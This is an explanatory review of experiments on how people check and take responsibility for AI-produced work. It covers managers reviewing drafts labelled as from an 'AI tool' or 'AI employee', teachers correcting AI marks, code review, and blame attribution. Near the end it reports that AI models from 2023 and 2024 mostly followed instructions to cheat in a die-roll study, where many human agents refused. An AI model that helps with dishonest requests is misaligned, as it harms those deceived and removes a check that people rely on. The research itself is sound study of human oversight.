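Wiles and colleagues reran the model with the human group as the baseline and treat the result as evidence that managers oversee AI employees differently from human ones. The second run is not an independent test, because changing the baseline only rearranges the same model. Both versions give the same estimates, with the same standard errors, of how much the AI employee label's effect depends on the chart.

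The descriptions also differed in length of service. Managers in the tool group read that they had "recently started using" the software, whereas ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. It is reasonable to check a new tool more closely than a system with a six-month record. Length of service can't be the whole explanation, because Alex had also been there for six months and managers did not check his drafts any less well. But people may interpret six months differently for software, as a sign that the company has tested the system and kept it.

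### Less careful reading or fewer objections

Among managers in chart companies, estimated precision fell from 0.70 to about 0.62 under the AI employee label. It should have risen if they had noticed just as many errors but been more reluctant to flag them.

Based on the averages, the tool group would make about 37 correct flags and 16 mistaken ones in documents with 100 errors, while the AI employee group would make about 30 correct flags and 18 mistaken ones. Only the correct flags were fewer in the AI employee group, whereas reluctance to criticise should have reduced both kinds.

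This suggests that the managers examined the documents less well. They may have become worse at telling errors from correct work or just skipped some passages. It's unclear which, because the fall in precision is uncertain and Wiles and colleagues don't report how long anyone spent on each page. Either way, encouraging managers to be blunter about an AI colleague's work would probably do little good.

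Asking managers how carefully they check would not have revealed the problem. In the first survey, 66% of managers in chart companies said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% of other managers. But the managers in chart companies had lower average scores than the others, even when they read that the drafts came from a tool.

### Asking someone else to check

After the review, the researchers asked managers whether they wanted someone else to check the documents too. When the answer carried no reward or penalty, about 97% of the tool group said yes, so the researchers learned very little from it. They then tied the answer to a reward. Managers who asked for another review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't ask kept the tickets they had.

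In chart companies, half of the tool group asked for another review on these terms. The AI employee label raised this share by 22 percentage points, or 44%. Wiles told Dunham that these managers were "kicking it down the road" because they felt the work was already not their job. The version of the paper that Heil describes calls this a "hot potato" effect and notes that requesting further review creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone, which may reduce the blame for any errors.

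Asking was usually the right choice under the experiment's rules, though. Managers in these companies caught well under half of the errors on average, so most stood to gain tickets by asking. Wiles and colleagues also measured how often people chose correctly, by asking when they had done badly and not asking when they had done well. In chart companies, the AI employee label raised this rate by about 17 points. Managers who read about ALEX-3 reviewed the work less well, but they were also more likely to get help when they needed it.

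Whether more errors would reach the final document depends on the second reviewer. Suppose the second reviewer catches a share *r* of the errors that the first one missed, and that managers are equally likely to ask for help however well they did. In the chart companies, the total share of errors caught would then be:

- AI tool: 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.50 × *r*
- AI employee: 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.72 × *r*

The two totals are equal when *r* is about 0.37. A second reviewer who caught 37% of the remaining errors, about the same rate as the first reviewer's under the tool label, would make up for all the additional errors missed because of the AI employee label.

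That is probably optimistic. The errors that remain after one review are likely to be harder to catch. The second reviewer may also read that an AI employee wrote the draft, and pass it on too. And a company would be paying for many more reviews to get the same result. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second reviews, so nobody knows whether the extra requests would have helped.

The accountability scores moved in the same direction. In chart companies, managers in the tool group assigned 51% of the accountability to themselves and 19% to the AI system. The AI employee label lowered the manager's share by about 9 points and raised the share assigned to the AI, which can't be disciplined or sued, by about 8. Managers still held themselves more accountable than the AI. The evidence for this shift is weaker than for the requests, since chance would produce as large a difference between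 the two kinds of company about 6% of the time.

The experiment doesn't establish that managers checked less because they felt less responsible. They assigned the points after finishing the review, so some might have given more of the accountability to ALEX-3 because they knew they had rushed. Testing the explanation would require changing how responsible people feel before they start, for example by telling some of them that they will have to defend their corrections.

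### Why press reports give different figures

News reports give the fall in errors caught as 16%, 17% or 18%, and some apply it to all managers. These figures must refer to the chart companies, because the effect across all managers was close to zero.

The 16% figure is the fall in F1, from 0.44 to about 0.37, in the March 13, 2026 version of the paper. Dunham gives the same figure from the version published on July 1 and correctly explains that it applies only to managers whose companies list AI agents on a chart. Recall, not F1, measures the share of errors caught, and it fell 19%, from 0.37 to 0.30. The 17% figure comes from Heil's account of the retitled version.

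The 18% comes from a Harvard Business Review article by Kropp, Bedard, Hsu and Lisa Krayer of the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose researchers ran the experiment with Wiles. *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), BCG's short summary of the article, attributes the figure to a study of more than 1,200 managers and doesn't mention the subgroup. But the summary also gives a 9-point fall in individual accountability and an 8-point rise for the AI, which match the results for the chart companies, so the 18% almost certainly describes the same people. It may reflect a different measure or an earlier calculation.

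Later coverage presented this as a general finding. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, reported that people caught 18% fewer errors when the work seemed to come from an AI employee, and were 44% more likely to pass on questionable work. Neither figure holds for managers in general. Fortune (2026) reported that treating AI as staff is making human employees worse at their jobs. The experiment can't support that claim because it tested only one short description in a 20-minute exercise and did not follow anyone at work.

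Krass's article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, correctly reports that the overall differences were insignificant. But it describes the 16% as a fall in "monitoring intensity", which the experiment did not measure. It also says that managers checked most carefully when they thought a person had done the work. That fits the estimates for the chart companies, but across all managers the human and tool groups scored almost the same.

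### Other labels, and the word "assistant"

No published experiment on office work seems to compare "assistant", "agent", "copilot", "teammate" or "expert" with another label and count the errors people catch or the decisions they overrule. The nearest test changed the AI's identity instead of its role. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, recruited 750 people online to decide which students to invite to a job interview. Each participant saw details about a candidate, such as grades and work experience, and a recommendation from an AI. The AI had a human-like, robot-like or generic identity and presented its recommendations in positive, negative or neutral terms.

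Sánchez Olszewski expected participants to follow the human-like AI more often, but they agreed with it less. Whether the wording was positive or negative made no significant difference. If lower agreement meant closer checking, the result would suggest that making software seem human improves oversight, roughly the opposite of what happened in the chart companies.

But how often people agree with advice is a poor measure of how carefully they check it. The model behind the recommendations was right about 83% of the time, so someone who rejected more of them without examining the candidates any better would usually make more mistakes. The participants were also members of the public who received a single recommendation about each candidate, whereas the managers had to find errors scattered through whole documents. A human-like identity could make people more sceptical of advice but less thorough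 when checking a long document.

The manager experiment can't show the effect of calling the drafter an "assistant" either, because it used that word neutrally under every label. After the review, all the managers answered a question about how much authority to give an assistant like the one they had worked with.

The effect of calling an AI an "assistant" probably depends on the rest of the sentence. "You used an AI assistant to draft the budget" is close to the tool description, and managers would presumably still see the draft as their own. "Your AI assistant has drafted the budget" is closer to the description of ALEX-3, because somebody else seems to have done the work. Companies use both kinds of sentence. If the important difference is who appears to have written the draft, as Wiles suggests, the choice between these two wordings could matter more than the choice between "assistant"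 and "employee".

An experiment could test this by giving managers the same drafts and changing first only the noun, then only who did the drafting, while keeping the name and length of service the same. If scores vary as much as they did among these managers, the experiment would need about 140 people per description to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 0.07 in F1. A single word probably has a smaller effect than a whole paragraph, and detecting a fall of 0.02 would take about 1,700 people per description.

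## Whether people check a machine's work differently from a person's

Knowing that software did the work may change how carefully people check it, even if calling the software a "tool" or an "employee" does not. In the manager experiment, though, managers caught about the same share of errors when they read that a human employee had written the drafts. Experiments with teachers, doctors and programmers have had mixed results, partly because many of them measured what people thought of the work, not whether they corrected it.

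### A wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

The best evidence of a difference comes from school marking. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. About half read that a colleague had marked it, and the rest read that an AI grading system had.

The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers out of five, which deserved 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved 2, so the 5 was too lenient. Chance decided both the source and the direction of the error. The teachers then entered the mark that they thought the work deserved, and the researchers calculated how far it was from the fair one:

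Fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

The fair mark is 8, so a teacher who raises the harsh 5 to 7 has a gap of 1, and one who leaves it at 5 has a gap of 3. The gap doesn't depend on direction, so raising the mark to 9 would also give a gap of 1.

| Mark shown | Fair mark | Average gap, colleague | Average gap, AI | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
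| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. This estimate adjusts for the teachers' subjects, counties and backgrounds, including how generously they had marked a practice exercise. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Both are fair estimates because assignment was random, so the size of the effect is less certain than a single percentage suggests.

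When the mark was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an increase as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues also analysed both groups together and report that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks. The separate estimates support this less strongly, because they differ by 0.41 with a standard error of about 0.28, by a rough calculation that treats them as independent. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that teachers defer to an AI's harsh marks than that they treat its lenient marks differently.

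Under both labels, teachers also ended up further from the fair mark when the 5 was too lenient. A school that wanted accurate marks would gain more from addressing this leniency than from changing who appears to have done the marking.

### Deference when the answer is easy to find

The teachers also saw a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. They could work out the fair mark by counting, whereas the managers had to find errors scattered through a budget. The list makes the experiment a good test of deference, because a difference in results between the labels is unlikely to come from teachers misunderstanding the student's work. But the experiment is not much use for estimating how many errors teachers would find without the list.

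Real marking is harder, and Goulas and colleagues note that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers either rely more on an AI or trust their own judgement more. The stakes in the study were also low, since no student received these marks and the reward for completing the survey was a 50-cent donation to charity. Half of the teachers finished it in about seven minutes or less.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they were generally sceptical of AI marking. At the end of the survey, they were on average slightly unwilling to let AI grade students and slightly inclined to consider it unethical. Most of the reservations they wrote down were that software would miss personal circumstances, such as illness or a difficult home. Those concerns should have made them quicker to raise a harsh AI mark, but they raised it less.

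### Does strictness look like competence?

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The support for this comes from questions that the teachers answered after marking, about the grader's ability, responsibility, fairness, intentions and reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the label's effect runs through each of these perceptions:

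Indirect effect = (effect of the AI label on the perception) × (relation between the perception and the fairness gap)

For harsh marks, the indirect effect was 0.218 through perceived ability and 0.143 through perceived responsibility, or 73% and 47% of the total effect of 0.30. These percentages add up to 120%, so they can't be separate shares. They overlap because teachers who thought a grader was capable also tended to think it was responsible.

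The positive sign of the indirect effect for harsh marks is harder to explain. It requires the label's effect on perceived ability and perceived ability's effect on distance from the fair mark to have the same sign. Goulas and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the AI label raised perceived ability, which made teachers more willing to leave the harsh mark alone. But they also report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's for both harsh and lenient marks. If the label lowered perceived ability, the path they describe should have a negative sign, as it does for lenient marks. The sign could then be positive only if teachers with a lower opinion of the grader ended up further from the fair mark, which is a different and rather strange explanation.

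The ratings also suggest that teachers may have corrected a colleague's harsh mark more firmly because it seemed unkind, while the AI's harsh mark may not have provoked the same reaction. Teachers thought less of a colleague who had marked harshly than of one who had marked leniently, but their opinion of the AI hardly depended on which way it had erred. The experiment had no group that saw the mark without a source, so we can't tell whether the AI label discouraged correction or the colleague label encouraged it.

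The timing of the questions adds to the doubt, because a teacher who had just left the 5 in place might have rated the grader more highly to justify the decision. Goulas and colleagues sensibly asked the questions after the marking so that they wouldn't influence the marks. They describe the mediation results as suggestive.

The researchers are also cautious about which teachers deferred most. For harsh marks, the AI label increased the gap by 0.46 among teachers younger than 51, 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, 0.53 among humanities teachers and 0.49 among those most confident with technology. The estimates for the other teachers were small and not significant. Monash Business School presents these results as a warning about the people leading the adoption of AI in schools.

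But a significant effect in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. Goulas and colleagues point out that some of the intervals overlap, including those for age. The label "less confident with technology" is also relative. The median teacher rated their skill at 4 on a scale from −5 to 5, so many teachers below the median probably felt quite competent.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

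Psychologists debated whether people underuse or overuse machine advice well before modern chatbots. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey gave that name to the tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Their participants lost confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. Many avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human.

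Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported the opposite tendency. In six experiments, members of the public followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured this as the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 100, receives advice of 200 and settles on 140 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. The right weight depends on how accurate the advice is. Moving most of the way towards excellent advice is sensible, but in this example any move towards 200 is a mistake if the truth is below 100.

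The two findings can both be right if people start with a favourable view of algorithms and lose it when they see one fail. Two experiments on chest X-rays fit this explanation. In *Do as AI say*, published in 2021, physicians received both correct and incorrect advice, and radiologists rated it lower when it was labelled as AI. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* used the same materials two years later but gave only correct advice. The label then had little effect on ratings, and physicians diagnosed more accurately when the advice was labelled as AI. That improvement doesn't show that they checked the advice more carefully, because following correct advice more closely also makes people more accurate. The two studies also involved different physicians, so the absence of errors may not be the only reason the results differ.

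A bad experience can make people more careful only if they notice it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients into those who were highly sensitive to a treatment and those who were not. Physicians treated a series of patients and saw the results, from which they could have learned that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so. The experiment didn't compare the AI with a human adviser, so physicians might have had the same difficulty with a colleague's classification.

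The teachers saw an obvious mistake, so algorithm aversion would predict that they would correct the AI more firmly than the colleague. When the marks were too harsh, they corrected the AI less firmly. One wrong mark may be too little experience to change anyone's view, or people may excuse an error that looks like high standards. Goulas and colleagues randomised whether the marks were too harsh or too lenient, which they say earlier research on algorithm aversion had not done. If they had tested only harsh marks, they would have concluded that teachers defer to AI, but they found no difference for lenient marks.

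The task also matters. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI when they considered it more capable than humans and the task didn't require personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. They preferred humans when they thought AI was less competent. By this reasoning, a manager might trust an AI to add up a budget but not to decide whose job to cut.

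Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from about 76,000 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Its size varied with the task and the term used for the AI, and it has changed over time, so a result from 2015 may not describe people who now use AI every day. These averages mostly concern consumers' preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about whether someone who dislikes an AI will find its mistakes.

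### A low opinion offers little protection

People can think less of a machine's advice and still fail to catch its errors. In *Do as AI say*, radiologists read X-rays with advice that was sometimes incorrect. Human experts wrote all of it, including the advice labelled as AI, so its quality didn't depend on the label. The radiologists thought less of the "AI" advice, but incorrect advice made their diagnoses significantly worse under either label.

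Research on code review, in which programmers check a colleague's changes before adding them to a product, suggests something similar. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) comes closest to measuring corrections. Its 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed change that was either correct or incorrect and was labeled as written by either a human or an AI. The label had no detectable effect on their decisions. Participants accepted incorrect changes more often when the code was complex, so simplifying the code may improve oversight more than telling reviewers who wrote it.

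AI use also seems to affect programmers' opinions of one another less where it is normal. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 software engineers at Microsoft review the same four pieces of code. Notes showed the author's rank and whether the author had used AI. Disclosing AI use changed neither the engineers' ratings nor the number of comments they left. They rated both the code and its author higher when the author was listed as senior.

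The note described a person who used AI, so it resembles the "AI tool" label more than the "AI employee" one. It was not highlighted, so some engineers may not have noticed it. Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, but the researchers counted comments without reporting whether those comments identified the bugs. A reviewer who left three comments about style would therefore score higher than one who left a single comment identifying the only serious bug.

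Butler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company. In that study, only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent. If this extends to finding errors, familiarity with AI may remove an unfair prejudice against good work, but also some of the suspicion that leads people to look for mistakes. The teachers who were confident with technology might be an example of this loss of suspicion, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

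### Looking for longer

Programmers often say that they are stricter with AI. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), 61% of 239 practitioners reported requiring more evidence before approving a change written by AI. The share who said they would block a change while they still had doubts was 19% for human work and 44% for AI work. They may have good reasons, because real AI code can differ from human code and may have no author who understands it. But they are describing their own habits, and experiments with identical code only partly confirm what they say.

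Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, recorded the eye movements of 32 software practitioners reviewing code written by people. Some sections were falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled sections for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but the jumps their eyes made between resting points stayed the same length. Shorter jumps would have suggested closer, line-by-line reading, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that participants spent more time without reading more thoroughly, though many believed they had.

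That may be a little harsh on the participants. Someone who reads every line twice would take longer without making shorter jumps, and could well find more errors. But the researchers didn't measure how many of the planted faults people found, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the extra time helped.

The notice also contained the instruction supposedly given to the AI, and 14 participants said they used it in their review. Some repeatedly compared the instruction with the code. A useful statement of what the code should do might have held their attention no matter who had written the code.

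*A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), an earlier laboratory experiment, did find that developers who knew an AI had written some faulty code were better at checking and repairing it than those who didn't know. They also seemed to search through the code more and to have a higher mental workload. Only 28 students took part, as Rahman and colleagues note, and the experiment compared knowing the source with not knowing it, not an AI with a named human. Still, this is some evidence that disclosing AI authorship can help when people have time to act on it and have to repair the code, not just approve it.

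### Effort after the AI has finished

A source label might also change how much people add to a piece of work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, asked 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate three slogans encouraging people to drink more water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and the other half read that AI marketing software had. At the end, the researchers invited everyone to suggest a slogan of their own.

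About 26% did. The AI label lowered this share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13% in relative terms. (The summary in Brookings' *When people think AI did the creative work, task meaning and effort* mistakenly calls this a 13% increase in one place.) People also found the task slightly less meaningful under the AI label, by about 0.07 standard deviations, and thought the identical slogans were less creative and less persuasive.

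Most of the fall in effort came from the Dutch participants, whose share dropped by more than 4 points. In the American sample it dropped by about half a point, which could easily be chance. The difference between the countries could also be chance, so it is too early to conclude that the label discourages the Dutch but not Americans.

Nikolova and colleagues suggest that people may see less need for human creativity once a machine has done the creative part. A reviewer who feels this way might approve an AI's adequate draft without trying to improve it. But participants in the experiment wrote new slogans and had no errors to find, which is a different task from checking existing work.

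Other measures of effort give different results. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people the same short story with either a human or an AI label. The AI label lowered their opinion of the story but not what they would pay or do to read the rest. Nikolova and colleagues report that, among those who went on to a typing task to earn the ending, people who had seen the AI label typed about 19% more words. These people had chosen to continue, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Reading time, the closest of these measures to checking, was about the same under both labels.

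## Who feels responsible when an AI did the work

Wiles's explanation of the manager experiment is that people treat an AI employee's draft as delegated work. This assumes that the label makes managers feel less responsible for the draft, and that feeling less responsible makes them check it less closely. Either assumption could be false. The label could change whom people blame without changing how closely they check, and people could check less closely for reasons unrelated to blame.

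Researchers have mostly tested the two steps separately. Psychologists who study blame ask people to divide it after something has gone wrong, and usually give them nothing to check. Those who study accountability tell people they will have to answer for their work, then count their errors, but rarely vary what they call the machine.

### Feeling responsible and being liable

Felt responsibility is how answerable someone feels for an outcome, and formal responsibility is whether they can be punished or sued for it. Among people, the two often go together. An accountant who gets a budget badly wrong will probably feel bad and may also lose their job.

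When software does the work, the responsibility a manager feels can differ from the responsibility they formally hold. If a manager gives ALEX-3 20 of 100 points of accountability, nobody can enforce that share, because ALEX-3 has no salary to cut and no money to pay damages. The company will still hold the manager as accountable as before, but the manager now feels less responsible, and so feels less reason to check the work despite having just as much to lose.

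Formal responsibility can also be unfair. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical article on AI decision support, notes that blaming or punishing someone usually assumes that they knew what they were doing and had control over it. A manager who had the ledger and an hour to read it before signing a form meets both conditions, but one who signed the same form with two minutes and no ledger hardly meets either.

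### Dividing blame between a person and an AI

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people held a human worker more responsible for a mistake when the worker's teammate was an AI. In four experiments, 1,801 people recruited online read about a bank employee who processed loans with either a colleague or an AI system. They then learned that an investigation had found the team responsible for a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Nothing in the story showed which of the two had caused it.

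Participants divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant the employee was fully responsible. In some versions they imagined being that employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| Study | Whose share | Paired with a colleague | Paired with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Their own | 41 | 48 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | Another person's | 51 | 65 |
| 2, minor harm | Another person's | 54 | 65 |
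| 3 (296 people) | Their own | 48 | 59 |
| 4 (601 people) | Their own | 45 | 56 |
| 4 | Another person's | 55 | 64 |

The human's share of the responsibility was higher alongside an AI every time. The studies were not preregistered, but four results in the same direction are decent evidence for this kind of story. The test is fairly easy to pass, though, because people lose nothing by accepting the blame for an imaginary loan.

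People also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the serious-harm version of Study 2, the standard deviation was 11 points when both team members were human and 23 when one was an AI. Most people apparently split the responsibility about evenly between two human colleagues. Their answers varied much more with an AI on the team, so some of them probably did blame the software.

Nyilasy and colleagues think that people hold the human responsible because they see the AI as less autonomous, meaning less free to choose what it does. In Study 2, perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the AI raised the human's share of the blame. Participants rated autonomy just after dividing the blame, on the same kind of scale, so some may have been keeping their answers consistent. In Study 4, participants credited the AI with much less of a mind than the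 colleague, but this difference did not explain how they divided the responsibility.

### The same act by a person and by an AI

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied autonomy directly. Participants from the UK and the US read about a theft in which a person gave an AI an instruction and the AI hacked bank accounts. In some versions the person told the AI to hack the accounts. In others the instruction was only to make money, and the AI chose the illegal method. The researchers then swapped the roles, so that an AI instructed a person. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so blaming one more didn't require blaming the other less.

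| Who instructed whom | Instruction | Blame for the instructor | Blame for the hacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person instructed AI | Make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
| AI instructed person | Make money by hacking | 57 | 87 |
| Person instructed AI | Make money | 50 | 74 |
| AI instructed person | Make money | 26 | 94 |

Participants accepted following orders as an excuse for an AI but not for a person. An AI that hacked accounts on instruction was rated 47, while a person who did the same on an AI's instruction was rated 87. Carro and Lagnado again attribute this to autonomy, since a person could have refused. But when the AI chose the method itself, participants blamed it more than its user. Letting it choose the goal as well did not significantly change how far they saw it as the cause.

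This helps explain the manager experiment, where the "AI employee" label shifted responsibility from managers to the AI in companies that list agents on their organization charts. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI with a person, while the manager experiment compared two labels for an AI, "tool" and "employee". If people assign responsibility according to autonomy, they should assign nearly all of it to the user when the AI is a tool, and some of it to the AI when it has a job title and its own tasks. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse for an AI with broad delegated authority.

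Managers in the same companies kept more accountability when the human Alex had written the draft than when ALEX-3 had, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the loan experiments. Rank could explain this, because Alex reported to the manager and managers usually answer for their subordinates, whereas the colleague at the bank seemed to be an equal. The difference could also be chance, given how few managers were in that group.

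### A tool that still gets some of the blame

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, the experiment most relevant to the word "assistant", Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to rate the responsibility of a driver and an "AI-assistant" on a scale from −100 to 100. In the story, the driver was at a junction with poor visibility, and the assistant could warn of an approaching car. The assistant was either switched on or inactive, it communicated by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, and the story ended with or without a crash.

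When there was a crash, participants held the driver 28 points less responsible if the assistant had been active, and the assistant 47 points more responsible. They still held the driver 68 points more responsible than the assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, the assistant's rating was 137 points higher if it had been active, and it received about as much credit as the driver. Yet participants mostly described the assistant as a tool, and people don't usually praise or blame tools.

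A follow-up with 194 people replaced the AI with a warning system that didn't use AI. Longin and colleagues conclude that responsibility then stayed with the driver, but their figures only partly support this. The plain system's responsibility rating did not rise when it was active, so people do seem to treat AI as a different kind of thing. But the driver's rating fell by 17 points (95% interval about 6 to 29), although the effect was not significant in the researchers' regression model. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI, which is only 11 points more, and a rough calculation puts the standard error of that difference at about 8. People may therefore hold a driver less responsible when any warning system is active, whether or not it uses AI.

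Longin and colleagues doubt that the word "assistant" led participants to assign some of the responsibility to the AI, because participants saw the system as a tool and did not hold the talking version more responsible than the vibrating one. Their doubt is reasonable, but the experiment can't settle the question because every AI in it was called an "assistant". The results do suggest that calling an AI a tool, or getting people to agree that it is one, won't keep all of the responsibility with its user.

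These participants judged strangers or imagined themselves in a story, after the harm had occurred, and none of them checked any work. But a reviewer has to decide how carefully to check before anyone knows whether there is an error.

### Does accountability make people check?

Experiments with flight simulators give the best evidence on effort. In *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended what to do, but it gave no message for 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these 6 events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%).

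The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the gauges were always right and the aid was sometimes wrong. They even underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the unaided group, because the aid was usually right.

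Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce such errors. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events when the aid was silent and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. This is the clearest support for the second step of the explanation, because the researchers changed accountability first and counted errors afterwards.

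A smaller experiment is consistent with this. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

The result was less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in cockpits with automated displays. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation did check it more, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Feeling accountable may not have caused the extra checking, since conscientious pilots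 may be more likely to do both.

Pilots already know that they answer for the aircraft, so hearing it from an experimenter may have added very little. The same could be true of a finance director. If so, telling people they are accountable would help most when they had not thought of the outcome as theirs, as with a manager who regards the budget as ALEX-3's work.

It is also unclear whether accountability changes people's behavior by making them feel responsible. In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how much they shared and in their scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The question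 may have been a poor measure of responsibility, or 40 people may have been too few to show a difference. Or expecting an interview may have changed what people did without much changing how responsible they felt.

### When expecting to answer for it helps

Accountability often fails to improve thinking, and sometimes makes it worse. According to Wilkins's summary of a 1999 research review by Lerner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, it helped most when people learned, before making a decision, that they would have to answer to an audience whose views they didn't know. People who can't guess what the audience wants to hear have to look for the weak points in their own reasoning, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism".

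In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock added that people must respect the audience and must not feel pressed to defend what they have already said or done. He said most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Someone who has already approved a budget has a reason to defend it, so asking about it afterwards may only produce better excuses.

People who know what their audience wants to hear may also tell them that. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting with real advertising staff, in which accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information that the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information. A manager whose boss has publicly championed ALEX-3 might hesitate to report that it can't add correctly.

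Employers can hold people to account for their process, meaning how they reached a decision, or for the outcome. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's paper on intelligence analysts, describes how each can fail. Process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts put their effort into looking rigorous. In a budget review, that would mean ticking every box on a checklist without opening the ledger. Outcome accountability can punish people for events they could not have foreseen, and it encourages them to play safe or manipulate the score.

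### Distance from the act

Responsibility may also depend on how directly a person has to specify what happens. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people reported ten private die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a machine do it. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest.

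The honest share among those who delegated depended on how they instructed the machine:

- About 75% were honest when they had to write a rule stating which number to report for each roll.
- About 50% were honest when they chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine.
- About 15% were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The figures were similar in two studies, of 597 and 801 people. In the larger study, people could choose whether to delegate, and its figures cover only those who did. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the lying to the machine and avoid thinking of themselves as liars, whereas writing a rule to report every 1 as a 6 is plainly an instruction to lie.

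The 15% probably exaggerates the effect. The dial had seven settings and only the extreme one counted as honest, so someone who picked at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the size of the reported rolls, which doesn't depend on that cut-off, and their main findings held.

In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and an AI. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more of it from the AI, so the form of the instruction clearly mattered, but any effect of instructing a machine was too small to detect. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully, even though they were paid to comply, while the AI models, from 2023 and 2024, mostly did as instructed. A manager who gives a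 task to software may therefore lose a check that a human subordinate would have provided.

Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. In the experiment in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, delegation made people more cooperative in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

The die rolls tested dishonesty rather than careless review, so they are only indirect evidence about checking. They suggest that a manager who tells ALEX-3 to "get costs under the target" might feel less responsible for the cuts than one who chooses them, and might prefer not to look at them. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings had raised a related worry about military software, that an interface can act as a "moral buffer" between operators and the consequences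 of their decisions. The paper made an argument about design and did not measure how operators behaved.

### The moral crumple zone

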